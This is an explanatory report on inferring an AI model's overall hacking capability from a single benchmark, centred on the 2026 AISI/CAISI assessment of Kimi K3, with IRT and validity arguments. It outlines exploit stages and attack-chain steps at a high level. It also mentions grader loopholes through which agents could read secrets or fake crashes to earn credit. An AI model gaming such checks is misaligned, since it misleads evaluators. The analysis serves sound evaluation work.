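# Inferring an AI model's overall cyber capability from a single benchmark

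## What does it mean to judge a model's hacking ability from one test?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write and run computer code, and some can use that skill to break into computer systems. Developers and governments therefore test new models for hacking ability. A thorough evaluation combines many tests, but sometimes evaluators can run only a few and must judge the model's overall ability from this partial assessment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test AI models for their governments, faced this problem in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published an overall cyber score for Kimi K3 based on a single benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

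Overall cyber capability is a model's ability across the range of skills that cyberattacks require. A benchmark score measures how well the model did on one set of tasks on one occasion. Inferring overall capability from that score takes several steps, and each step needs its own evidence.

### What the model does in a cyber test

A language model only produces text. To test its hacking ability, evaluators connect it to a scaffold, software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. The model and scaffold together form an agent. The agent reads its task, issues a command, and uses the result to choose the next one. It continues until it succeeds, gives up, or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt. The agent works on an isolated machine, which is meant to keep the attack away from real systems.

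Capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) are self-contained hacking puzzles, many taken from competitions for people. In the set that *Cybench* (2024) introduced, the agent works on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that includes security tools. Its instructions give the goal, the files and the address of any other machine involved. Each puzzle has a hidden string called the flag, such as hkcert22{mistakes-off-the-page}. Only a solver should be able to obtain the flag, so answers can be graded by comparing text. The puzzles cover code-breaking, websites, forensics and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes one way of running them. The agent gets a command line and the Python programming language, may submit three answers per puzzle, and attempts the whole set three times.

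Exploit-development tasks start after a flaw has been found. The agent has to write an exploit, which is code or input that lets an attacker use the flaw. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) has 41 such tasks, built from past bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. For each bug, the agent receives the vulnerable source code, working copies of the program, a short description and the patch that fixed the bug. It has up to 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one tool use, and may submit as many attempts as it likes. It is graded on how far it gets through a series of steps. It first has to reach the faulty code, then make the program misbehave or crash, then read and write memory inside V8's protected area, then do the same outside it, and finally take control of the program. The highest level is arbitrary code execution (ACE), where the attacker can run any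 code on the target. A second benchmark, *ExploitGym* (2026), covers ordinary programs and the Linux kernel as well as V8.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must chain many steps into a whole attack. CAISI describes one range, "The Last Ones", as imitating a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and must work out how to proceed on its own. AISI uses what it calls narrow cyber tasks to test specific skills, and ranges to test whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack without help.

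Other test formats include uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves a person's performance, and quizzes on security knowledge (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*). Quizzes require few resources, but they are weak evidence of hacking ability. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found that models' knowledge of security did not imply an ability to attack or defend.

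### Hacking is a bundle of skills

Security specialists usually describe an attack as a sequence. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, use a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin that runs from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods, divides the same ground into 14 tactics. For judging AI models, six skills cover most of it:

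- reconnaissance, or learning what machines, software and people the target has;
- finding flaws in that software or in how someone has set it up;
- writing exploits for the flaws;
- moving through a network from the first machine to more valuable ones, often with stolen passwords;
- staying undetected while doing so;
- running a long operation, which includes keeping track of what has worked and recovering from mistakes.

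The three examples above exercise very different parts of this list.

| Skill | CTF puzzles (Cybench) | Exploit tasks (ExploitBench) | Cyber range (The Last Ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Little: the task names the target | No | Yes, inside the network |
| Finding flaws | Yes, in small puzzles | No: the agent receives the bug and its patch | Yes, though the designers put an attack path there on purpose |
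| Writing exploits | In some puzzles | Yes, against a heavily defended program | Where the path requires it |
| Moving through a network | No | No | Yes |
| Staying undetected | No | No | No: alarms carry no penalty |
| Running a long operation | Little | Long work on a single bug | Yes |

A model's results on the separate skills don't show whether it has the last one, linking them together. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark description by Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, points out that a model may do well at reconnaissance, exploitation and gaining higher access rights as separate tasks, yet fail completely when it has to combine them. The row on staying undetected is also typical of the field. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that cyber evaluations often overlook evasion, avoiding detection and persistence (keeping access to a machine once inside).

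### Four steps from a score to a danger

Someone who reads a benchmark score and concludes that a model is dangerous has made four inferences:

1. from the score to skill on those tasks;
2. from skill on those tasks to skill on similar tasks;
3. from skill on similar tasks to overall cyber capability;
4. from overall cyber capability to danger in the world.

The chain is a version of one that the measurement theorist Michael Kane developed for educational tests. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain Kane's scheme for people who examine doctors. An examiner first assumes that the mark reflects the performance, then that the performance reflects how the candidate would do across the test's whole domain, then that the test setting reflects real life, and last that the result is a sound basis for a decision. The chain here ends at danger and leaves out the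 decision, which also depends on the drawbacks of the alternatives.

An invented example shows how each step can fail even when the one before it is correct. An evaluator tests a model called Heron on 30 known bugs in a program for reading PDF files, asking it to write a working exploit for each. Heron succeeds on 24.

The first step fails if the score includes tasks that Heron didn't really solve. For example, the grader might count a task as solved when a certain file appears on the test machine, and Heron might create the file without exploiting the bug. Even if all 24 exploits are real, the second step can fail. The bugs might be old, with published exploits for most of them in Heron's training data, and Heron might exploit only three of 30 unpublished bugs in the same program.

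Suppose Heron does just as well on the unpublished bugs, so the evaluator moves it to a simulated office network. There it fails to find the machine that holds the payroll files and locks itself out of the only account it has stolen. Its skill with PDF bugs is real and extends across such bugs, but the third step has failed. Finally, suppose Heron masters the office network too. In a real company, staff watch for intruders, and Heron scans the network so noisily that they disconnect it within minutes. Heron then has broad technical ability but does little damage to targets of that kind.

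A low score can mislead in the same ways. If Heron had solved only two of 30 bugs, its token budget might have been too small for the work. A model that is poor at PDF exploits may also be good at stealing passwords, which can give access to the same network without any exploit.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's approach to machine-learning benchmarks and summarize it as M(F) ∧ A → I. The measurement M of a set of models F supports an inference I only together with additional assumptions A, and stronger inferences need more assumptions. The paper gives three assumptions that suffice for the second step: the test items are independent of the model (for instance, it has not trained on them), they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. The third step requires evidence that results hold up on other tests and an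 argument that the tasks capture what matters about the ability. A weaker claim may hold even when a stronger one fails. For ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, Freiesleben and Zezulka found good evidence that the *ranking* of models carries over to other image tests, although the scores themselves often drop sharply.

Adding more tasks of the same kind does not strengthen a weak third step. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why, using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's argument that the same observations can fit several generalisations that make different predictions about the next case. Heron's 24 successes fit "good at hacking", "good at writing exploits" and "good at PDF bugs" equally well. Testing Heron on another 300 PDF bugs would measure its success rate very precisely but would not distinguish between the three descriptions, whereas testing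 it on an office network would.

Reynolds's main point concerns evidence from different studies. If one inference, C₁, has good support and the next, C₂, has good support as well, the two in sequence may still lack it:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here "Warr" stands for sufficient warrant, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making the first inference and then the second. Suppose a second laboratory measures "exploit skill" on websites and shows that models with high skill also do well on simulated networks. This result and the Heron result may both be sound, but nobody has shown that skill with PDF bugs is the same "exploit skill" the laboratory measured.

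### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, and argued that testers must investigate it whenever no single outcome or collection of tasks fully defines the quality of interest. Their running example was proneness to anxiety. The same applies to overall cyber capability, because no agreed list of tasks covers all of it.

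*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, lists the several kinds of evidence by their technical names, and three of them matter most here.

A test has content validity if its tasks represent all the important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. A benchmark of bugs in one browser engine may cover exploit-writing for that engine well but omit reconnaissance entirely.

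A test has convergent validity if models that do well on it also do well on other tests of the same ability. Its scores should also not simply reflect something unrelated, such as skill at producing answers in the required format. Disagreement between tests is hard to interpret because, as Cronbach and Meehl noted, when two tests don't correlate as expected, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea that one ability underlies both.

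A test score has predictive validity if it predicts behaviour that matters outside the test. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

The block test is the strongest argument for judging a model from one benchmark. It shows that a test can cover very little of a domain and still be a good guide to the rest, if people have checked that it is. Exploit tasks cover only part of cyber capability, so an overall estimate based on them alone needs evidence that exploit scores agree with other measures of cyber capability and predict how models perform on other cyber tasks.

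A test's validity depends on what it is used for. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which doctors no longer widely recommend for screening healthy men but still find useful for monitoring a cancer they have already diagnosed. A cyber benchmark could likewise be good enough for ranking two models but not for declaring either of them safe.

### Why evaluators test narrowly anyway

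Evaluators often lack full access to a model, which may run only on its developer's servers under conditions that rule out some tests. CAISI said it ran a "selective set" of evaluations on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted. AISI planned to run its broader tests once Moonshot had released the model's weights, the parameters that let anyone run it on their own machines. But a result is most useful before a release or soon after it, when people are still deciding what to do about the model, so a rough answer then may help them more than a careful one months later.

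Long tests also use a lot of computing. One pass through ExploitBench can take 12,300 turns (41 bugs at up to 300 turns each). CAISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, so ten attempts can use a billion tokens for one model. Adding active defenders, who can notice and counter an attack, makes a test more realistic, but RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes such tests as significantly more complex and expensive.

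There are also few good tests to choose from. A test is saturated when models solve so much of it that it no longer separates them, and RAND's results suggest that CTFs may be close to that point. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says the institute has built progressively harder evaluations since 2023 to keep up. An evaluator with room for one benchmark will sensibly pick one that is still hard enough to separate strong models, even if it covers only a small part of hacking. Some skills are therefore more likely than others to be left out of a partial assessment. The ability to stay undetected is among the first omitted, because testing it requires live defenders, which is expensive.

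## What did the Kimi K3 assessment test, and what did it conclude?

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July. The timing mattered because a developer can't take back weights once they are public. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that anyone can then copy an open-weight model, remove its safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it helping with attacks) and run it where nobody can see how it is used.

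The two institutes called their assessment preliminary. The published results come from two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones (TLO). CAISI does not explain why Kimi K3's hosting limited the choice of tests.

CAISI updated its page on 12 August without listing the changes, but the main results appear to be the same as in July. Shen (2026) reported the same ExploitBench score in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, the day after CAISI first published the assessment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, written at about the same time, gives matching figures for both tests.

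### ExploitBench: turning a known flaw into an attack

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench around V8 because it is hard to attack and runs on billions of devices, in Chrome, Edge and other software. For each of the benchmark's 41 bugs, all reported in 2024 or later, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit that achieves arbitrary code execution (ACE). The benchmark keeps V8's normal protections on, including the heap sandbox, an area of memory meant to contain the damage if an attacker corrupts the data inside it.

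Many earlier benchmarks gave a single pass or fail for each flaw. CyberGym, for example, covers 1,507 flaws in 188 software projects, but it mainly tests whether the model can reproduce a crash. Crashing a program is much easier than taking it over, so Lee and Brumley wanted to measure how far a model gets from a crash toward a takeover. They divide the work into five stages containing 16 graded achievements, which they call flags.

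| Stage | Flags | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw | 2 | Run the function that the patch changed, and the changed lines themselves |
| Trigger it | 3 | Make the vulnerable version behave differently from the fixed one, cause a memory error, and cause a crash |
| Gain control inside the sandbox | 4 | Find an object's address in memory, forge a fake object, and read and write memory within the sandbox |
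| Gain control outside the sandbox | 5 | Locate three protected regions of memory, then read and write anywhere in the program's memory |
| Take over | 2 | Make the program jump to an address that the grader picks, then run the attacker's own code (ACE) |

An ordinary program, not a language model, grades the exploits. To test whether an exploit can read memory, the grader hides a random number there that the exploit must return. To test for ACE, the grader generates a random label that the exploit must give to V8's main thread, which runs the JavaScript. JavaScript alone cannot do this, so success means the attacker's code is running.

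Each submission goes through three rounds with different random values and earns a flag only if it passes all three. This stops an agent from reusing a memory address that happened to work once, although it also denies credit to real exploits that work only some of the time. Lee and Brumley also found and closed two loopholes in early versions that let an agent read the grader's secrets from the disk or fake a crash by making the program exit with the right error code. These precautions make it fairly safe to assume that a high score reflects real work on the 41 bugs.

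The stages differ greatly in difficulty, so the score still needs careful reading. Reaching the flaw is easy when the agent has the patch, which shows where the flaw is. Lee and Brumley treat this stage as a minimum expectation. All nine models tested for their May 2026 paper reached the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 bugs in the standard set-up. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, reached it on all 41 and triggered 16 of the bugs, but never gained control inside the sandbox. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available, achieved ACE on 18. On those bugs, it usually had control inside the sandbox within about 60 turns but needed between 110 and 200 to finish.

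An agent also keeps every flag it earns, even if a later submission doesn't earn it again, so it can get credit for separate parts of an exploit without ever combining them.

ExploitBench leaves out delivering the exploit, as well as finding flaws and moving through networks. An attacker would normally have to get a victim to open a malicious web page. The grader instead runs the exploit in V8's own command-line program, so the agent never deals with a complete browser.

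The range of software is also narrow, since all 41 bugs are in one program. Even within that program, most models got further with bugs in WebAssembly, a format that lets web pages run compiled code, than with bugs in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. Lee and Brumley say this is because a WebAssembly bug usually involves a small, self-contained piece of code, whereas a compiler bug requires the model to reason about several stages of processing and their timing. Mythos Preview succeeded with both types, but a weaker model's score depends partly on which bugs the benchmark includes.

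### The Last Ones: attacking a simulated company

TLO covers much of what ExploitBench omits. The agent has to work through 32 steps, mostly in order. According to TechInformed, it first has to do reconnaissance and attack websites, then steal passwords and move between machines. Next it has to reverse-engineer software and exploit a command-and-control system, which sends instructions to other machines. Near the end it has to tamper with the system the company uses to build its software, and finally steal data.

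Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the share of steps completed overstates the share of work done. A model that reaches step 16 has done less than half of the work a complete attack requires. Very different runs can also produce the same average. A model that always stops at step 16 has the same average as one that completes the attack in half its runs and fails immediately in the rest.

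AISI also notes that when a model stalls, its progress chart doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The difference matters because someone with security experience might be able to help the model past a planning failure and then make good use of its technical skills.

The simulated company is an easier target than many real ones, partly because it has no security staff or defensive software. Even so, for a long time no AI model could complete the attack. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first to do so, in three of ten runs, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon followed, in two of ten. By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, four publicly released closed-weight models (models whose developers keep the weights private) had completed it.

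### What the tests found

The institutes compared Kimi K3 with the leading US models and with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. They considered GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026. Most of the figures below are in CAISI's text, but the 76% average and GLM-5.2's zero for ACE come from The Decoder's account.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
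| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Bugs on which the model achieved ACE | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in TLO | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete TLO attacks | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 7 of 10 and 6 of 10 for the two best |

CAISI labels Kimi K3's 32% on ExploitBench a "success rate", but the score gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 built no exploit that achieved ACE. CAISI does not explain how it turns the flags into a percentage. If all 16 flags count equally, a model would get 12.5% for reaching the faulty code on every bug, and 31% if it also earned all three triggering flags on every bug. It could therefore score about 30% without gaining any control over the program, though Kimi K3 may have earned its score in a different way, with fewer crashes and more progress inside the sandbox.

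On TLO, Kimi K3's average includes one complete attack. If the average covers all ten attempts, the other nine reached about step 15:

(10 × 17 − 32) / 9 ≈ 15.3

In a typical attempt, Kimi K3 got roughly halfway along the path by number of steps, but less than halfway by amount of work. From the one complete run, CAISI concluded that the model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it access to the network. This is a limited claim about real companies, but it goes further than the scores. TechInformed drew the narrower conclusion that Kimi K3 could finish the path under test conditions, which leaves open how reliably it could attack a real corporate network.

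Kimi K3 never completed the hardest stage of ExploitBench, yet it completed the whole of TLO once. These results are consistent because the tests require different things. V8 is among the best-defended programs in common use, while TLO's designers built a vulnerable network with a route through it. An attacker who cannot break into a modern browser can still do serious damage to a poorly defended company.

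The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. They tested the US closed-weight models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. The figures therefore compare the models' abilities and are a weaker guide to how much help an ordinary user could get from each. A user whose requests a US model refuses might get more help from Kimi K3, even though Kimi K3 is less capable at hacking.

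### Tests since the weights came out

Moonshot later released the weights, which should have removed the hosting problem. The usual tests AISI had planned to run at that point are much broader than the preliminary set. They include 96 narrow tasks, of which AISI uses 70 for comparisons with older models. The tasks cover finding and exploiting flaws, reverse engineering, attacks on websites and cryptography. Eighteen of the 70 are within reach of someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight need an expert with ten or more years in the field. AISI also has other cyber ranges besides TLO.

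Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a fuller evaluation of Kimi K3 since then. Two weeks before the Kimi K3 assessment, CAISI had published a more thorough, 21-page report on GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but there is no equivalent judgment for Kimi K3.

AISI tested another Moonshot model in December 2026, but it was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3. Moonshot had said in October that it had reduced the new model's offensive capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) nevertheless found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges. That result can't supply the missing evidence about Kimi K3, because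 a developer can change a model's hacking ability considerably between versions.

The closest thing to a broader evaluation of Kimi K3 is *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, for which Irregular, a private company, ran its own copy of the model on three sets of tests. Kimi K3 did well on Atomic Tasks, which are self-contained technical problems, and solved several that involved browser exploitation, forged certificates or breaking into more than one machine. It was also the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, where the model has to link many stages of an attack. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages of these challenges but had solved none. On FrontierCyber, which involves open-ended research into flaws in real targets, Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed success.

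Like the two institutes, Irregular ranks Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 and behind the best closed-weight models. This is useful support, since Irregular used different tests and had the model on its own machines. But Irregular gives no scores for most of its results, so they can't show whether the preliminary assessment got the size of the gap right.

### Scores, a comparison and an overall estimate

The preliminary assessment remains the main official evidence about Kimi K3's hacking ability. It makes three kinds of claim, which need different amounts of support.

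Kimi K3 achieved ACE on none of 41 bugs and finished one of ten attacks on a simulated network. These scores describe what happened on particular tasks, so a reader can accept them by trusting only that the institutes ran and graded the tests properly.

CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the most recent frontier models, meaning the strongest models available, in the institutes' preliminary evaluations. Both tests support this claim, but it is harder to judge because CAISI does not name the models behind the US averages in its text or say how many there were. It also does not describe a test of statistical significance there, so "significantly" may just mean "by a lot". Still, Kimi K3 trailed the US averages by 44 percentage points on ExploitBench and more than 11 steps on TLO. These gaps are wide enough that the order of the models on the two tests is probably right,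 whichever US models the institutes included.

The estimate of overall cyber capability is a much broader claim. CAISI normally combines a model's results from several benchmarks into one number, using a method based on item response theory (IRT), which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. It plots these numbers on a chart of US and Chinese models over time, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. Kimi K3's position on the chart depends on ExploitBench alone, as CAISI says when it explains why the model's confidence interval (the margin of uncertainty around the estimate) is wider than those of the other models.

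The estimate of overall capability did not use the TLO results. It would have been the same whether Kimi K3 had completed all ten attacks on the simulated network or failed at the first step every time. The estimate therefore omits the assessment's only evidence about reconnaissance, stolen passwords and movement through a network. Readers can also easily confuse the estimate with the benchmark result. Shen, for instance, called Kimi K3's 32.2% on ExploitBench its "overall score".

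The chart also compares Kimi K3's exploit-writing with other models' broader performance, because CAISI based every other model's position on a larger number of tasks from additional areas of hacking. This affects one of the assessment's main findings, that Kimi K3 outperforms GLM-5.2 "on the same preliminary cyber evaluations". CAISI refers readers to the chart for this finding, even though the two models' positions there come from different sets of tests. The assessment provides better evidence in its results from tests that both models took: 32% for Kimi K3 against 24% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and step 17 against step 11 on TLO.

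## How is an overall score calculated from a single benchmark?

CAISI can place Kimi K3 on the same chart as models that took several cyber tests because its method, item response theory (IRT), estimates each model's ability instead of averaging its test scores. Once CAISI knows how difficult a set of tasks is, it can estimate a model's ability from the model's results on those tasks. Even 41 exploit tasks are enough, provided that they require the same ability as other cyber tasks.

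Psychologists developed item response theory (IRT) for exams. A student who gets 60% on a hard paper may be better than one who gets 80% on an easy paper, so IRT estimates how hard each question was from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI (2026) compares AI models to students and benchmark tasks to exam questions.

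### Ability, difficulty and the chance of success

CAISI gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. This unit is called a logit, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) by e, or about 2.7. Statisticians call this the one-parameter logistic model, or 1PL, because each task has only one parameter, its difficulty.

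Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance. CAISI starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each task, and looks for the numbers that best fit the results. The usual way is to choose the values that make the observed results as probable as possible, which means maximizing

Σ [xᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ + (1 − xᵢⱼ) ln(1 − pᵢⱼ)]

Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if model i solved task j and 0 if it failed, and the sum runs over every model-task pair with a result. The calculation has to estimate abilities and difficulties together, because a task is hard if strong models fail it and a model is strong if it solves hard tasks.

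Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. A score is meaningful only relative to other scores on the same chart.

CAISI converts logits into points using the convention of Elo ratings in chess, where 400 points correspond to ten times the odds. Since ln 10 is about 2.303, one logit is about 400 / 2.303 = 174 points. The DeepSeek evaluation describes the same scale as 200 points for three times the odds, rounding down from the square root of 10, which is about 3.16.

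| Ability minus difficulty | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| −400 points | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| −174 points | 1 to 2.7 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| +174 points | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| +400 points | 10 to 1 | 91% |

In that evaluation, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 78% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 20% chance. Those scores combine five subjects, including mathematics and hacking. CAISI fits its cyber chart separately, so scores on that chart are not comparable with these. CAISI plots its estimate for Kimi K3 on the cyber chart but does not print the number.

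### Scoring a model that has skipped most of the tests

In an invented example, Osprey, an established model, solved 50% of a set of exploit tasks and 70% of a set of CTFs. Wren, a new model, was tested only on the same exploit tasks and solved 32%. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose all the tasks within a set are equally hard.

1. Set Osprey's ability at 0. Since it solves half the exploit tasks, their difficulty is also 0.
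2. Osprey's 70% on the CTFs puts their difficulty at −ln(0.7 / 0.3), or −0.85.
3. Wren's 32% on the exploit tasks puts its ability at ln(0.32 / 0.68), or −0.75. That is 131 points below Osprey.
4. Wren's chance of solving a CTF is therefore σ(−0.75 + 0.85), or about 52%.

Wren has never attempted a CTF, but its overall score implies that it would solve about half of them. This prediction depends entirely on the assumption that Wren's strength at CTFs relative to exploits is the same as Osprey's.

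CAISI's cyber chart connects tests in the same way. The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 lists four benchmarks that go into it: ExploitBench, CAISI's own CTF-Archive, and the older Cybench and CVE-Bench. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University, and CVE-Bench covers flaws in web applications. Models tested on more than one of these benchmarks link them. If no model had been tested on both Cybench and ExploitBench, low scores on ExploitBench could mean either that it was harder or that the models tested on it were weaker.

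Gaps in such a table are rarely random. The Stanford AIMS Lab, in a textbook chapter on AI measurement, notes that the pattern of missing results is informative because newer models tend to be more capable. Old models often have no results on new tests, and new models often have none on old tests, so a comparison across several years can depend heavily on a few models released in between.

CAISI also uses the method to estimate missing scores, known as imputation. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive puzzles, then reported a score of 32% for the whole set. CAISI doesn't say how many puzzles it ran, but suppose the model tried 100 and solved 40. Suppose also that the other 185 were harder, and that the model's fitted ability and the puzzles' fitted difficulties gave it an average 28% chance of solving each one. The expected total would then be 40 + 52 = 92 solved out of 285,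 or 32%.

This is a fairly modest use of IRT, because the missing tasks come from the same benchmark as the ones the model attempted. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using 192 models and eight benchmarks of how safely models behave. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to recover the full score. Their result supports estimating the rest of a benchmark from part of it, though they studied behaviour such as refusals and truthfulness, not hacking. Kimi K3's overall score requires a bigger inference, from one benchmark to other kinds of tasks.

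An imputed score is also poor evidence that the method works. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had a weakness on the puzzles CAISI skipped, the imputed score would be an average-looking guess that missed it. CAISI marks the 32% as imputed, but its GLM-5.2 report gives no margin of error for it, although it gives them for the measured scores in the same row.

### How precise is an estimate from 41 tasks?

The precision of an ability estimate depends on how many tasks the model attempts and how well they match its ability. A task that the model has a 50% chance of solving is the most informative. One that it would almost certainly solve, or almost certainly fail, reveals very little. If the task difficulties are known, the standard error of θ (the typical size of the error from chance) is

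SE(θ) = 1 / √Σp(1 − p)

where the sum covers every task the model attempted.

The calculations below are illustrations, not a reconstruction of CAISI's figures. They use Kimi K3's 32% on ExploitBench and treat each of the 41 tasks as a single yes-or-no trial with a 32% chance of success:

- Σp(1 − p) = 41 × 0.32 × 0.68 = 8.92
- SE(θ) = 1 / √8.92 = 0.335 logits
- 95% interval = ±1.96 × 0.335 × 174 = about ±114 points

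An error of 114 points would change the odds of solving a task by a factor of about 1.9. The interval would be wider if the tasks varied in difficulty. For example, if the model had a 60% chance on half the tasks and a 4% chance on the rest, its average would still be 32%, but the interval would be about ±143 points. The formula also treats the difficulties as known, but CAISI has to estimate them.

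If the model also attempts CTF-Archive's 285 puzzles, with a 39% chance of solving each, they add 67.8 to the sum and the interval shrinks to about ±39 points. In this calculation, the larger benchmark counts for much more than the smaller one. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation instead gave equal weight to each benchmark within a subject. Equal weighting here would give about ±59 points, because the noisier result from 41 tasks would count as much as the result from 285.

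CAISI's published intervals show the same pattern. In the DeepSeek evaluation, three of the four models have 95% intervals of ±27 or ±28 points. The fourth, GPT-5.4 mini, has an interval of ±46, probably partly because it has no score for one of the benchmarks.

Precision depends on the score as well as the number of tasks. Smarter Balanced's *Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*, a technical report on US school tests, gives each student a standard error that depends on the student's level. For a model with a 5% chance of solving each of the 41 tasks, the interval above would be about ±244 points instead of ±114. A model that solved none of them would have no finite estimate without a further assumption.

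### What the interval leaves out

All these intervals assume that a model has one ability that applies equally to every task. One way to relax the assumption is to let a model be better or worse on a particular benchmark than its general ability would suggest. If u is the size of that deviation, the formula becomes

p = σ(θ + u − δ)

Results from only one benchmark are not enough to separate θ from u. A model with middling general ability that is especially good at browser exploits produces the same results as a stronger model with no special skill at them.

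Suppose these deviations have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits across models. A model whose general ability would normally earn it 32% on ExploitBench could then easily score 22% or 44% because of how well that test suits it. The two sources of error combine as

√(0.335² + 0.5²) = 0.60 logits

and the 95% interval grows from ±114 to about ±205 points. Running more tasks from the same benchmark barely helps, as the table shows. Each row assumes a 32% chance of success per task, except that the CTFs use 39%.

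| Tests taken | Interval if one ability explains everything | Interval with benchmark-specific deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 41 exploit tasks | ±114 | ±205 |
| 410 exploit tasks | ±36 | ±174 |
| 41 exploit tasks and 285 CTFs | ±39 | ±133 |
| 41 tasks from each of four different benchmarks | ±57 | ±102 |

Using ten times as many exploit tasks shrinks the interval by only 15%, although it appears to shrink by two-thirds. Even an unlimited number of tasks would leave it at ±170. Four different benchmarks with 164 tasks in total give a much narrower interval than one benchmark with 410, assuming that the deviations on different benchmarks are unrelated. If the other three benchmarks also tested browser exploits, they would help much less.

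The 0.5 logits is an assumption, and CAISI has published no estimate of the real figure. That figure is unlikely to be zero, since GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive but trailed it on ExploitBench in CAISI's results. If it were 0.3 logits, the interval for 41 tasks would be about ±153 points.

The DeepSeek evaluation illustrates how much the choice of tests can matter. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6, then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was about level with GPT-5, then eight months old, and 199 points below Opus 4.6. That 199-point gap is seven times the ±28 points that CAISI gives for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek may have picked tests that favored its model, so an impartial choice would probably produce a smaller error. But an interval based on the number of tasks doesn't account for this kind of error, whoever chooses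 the tests.

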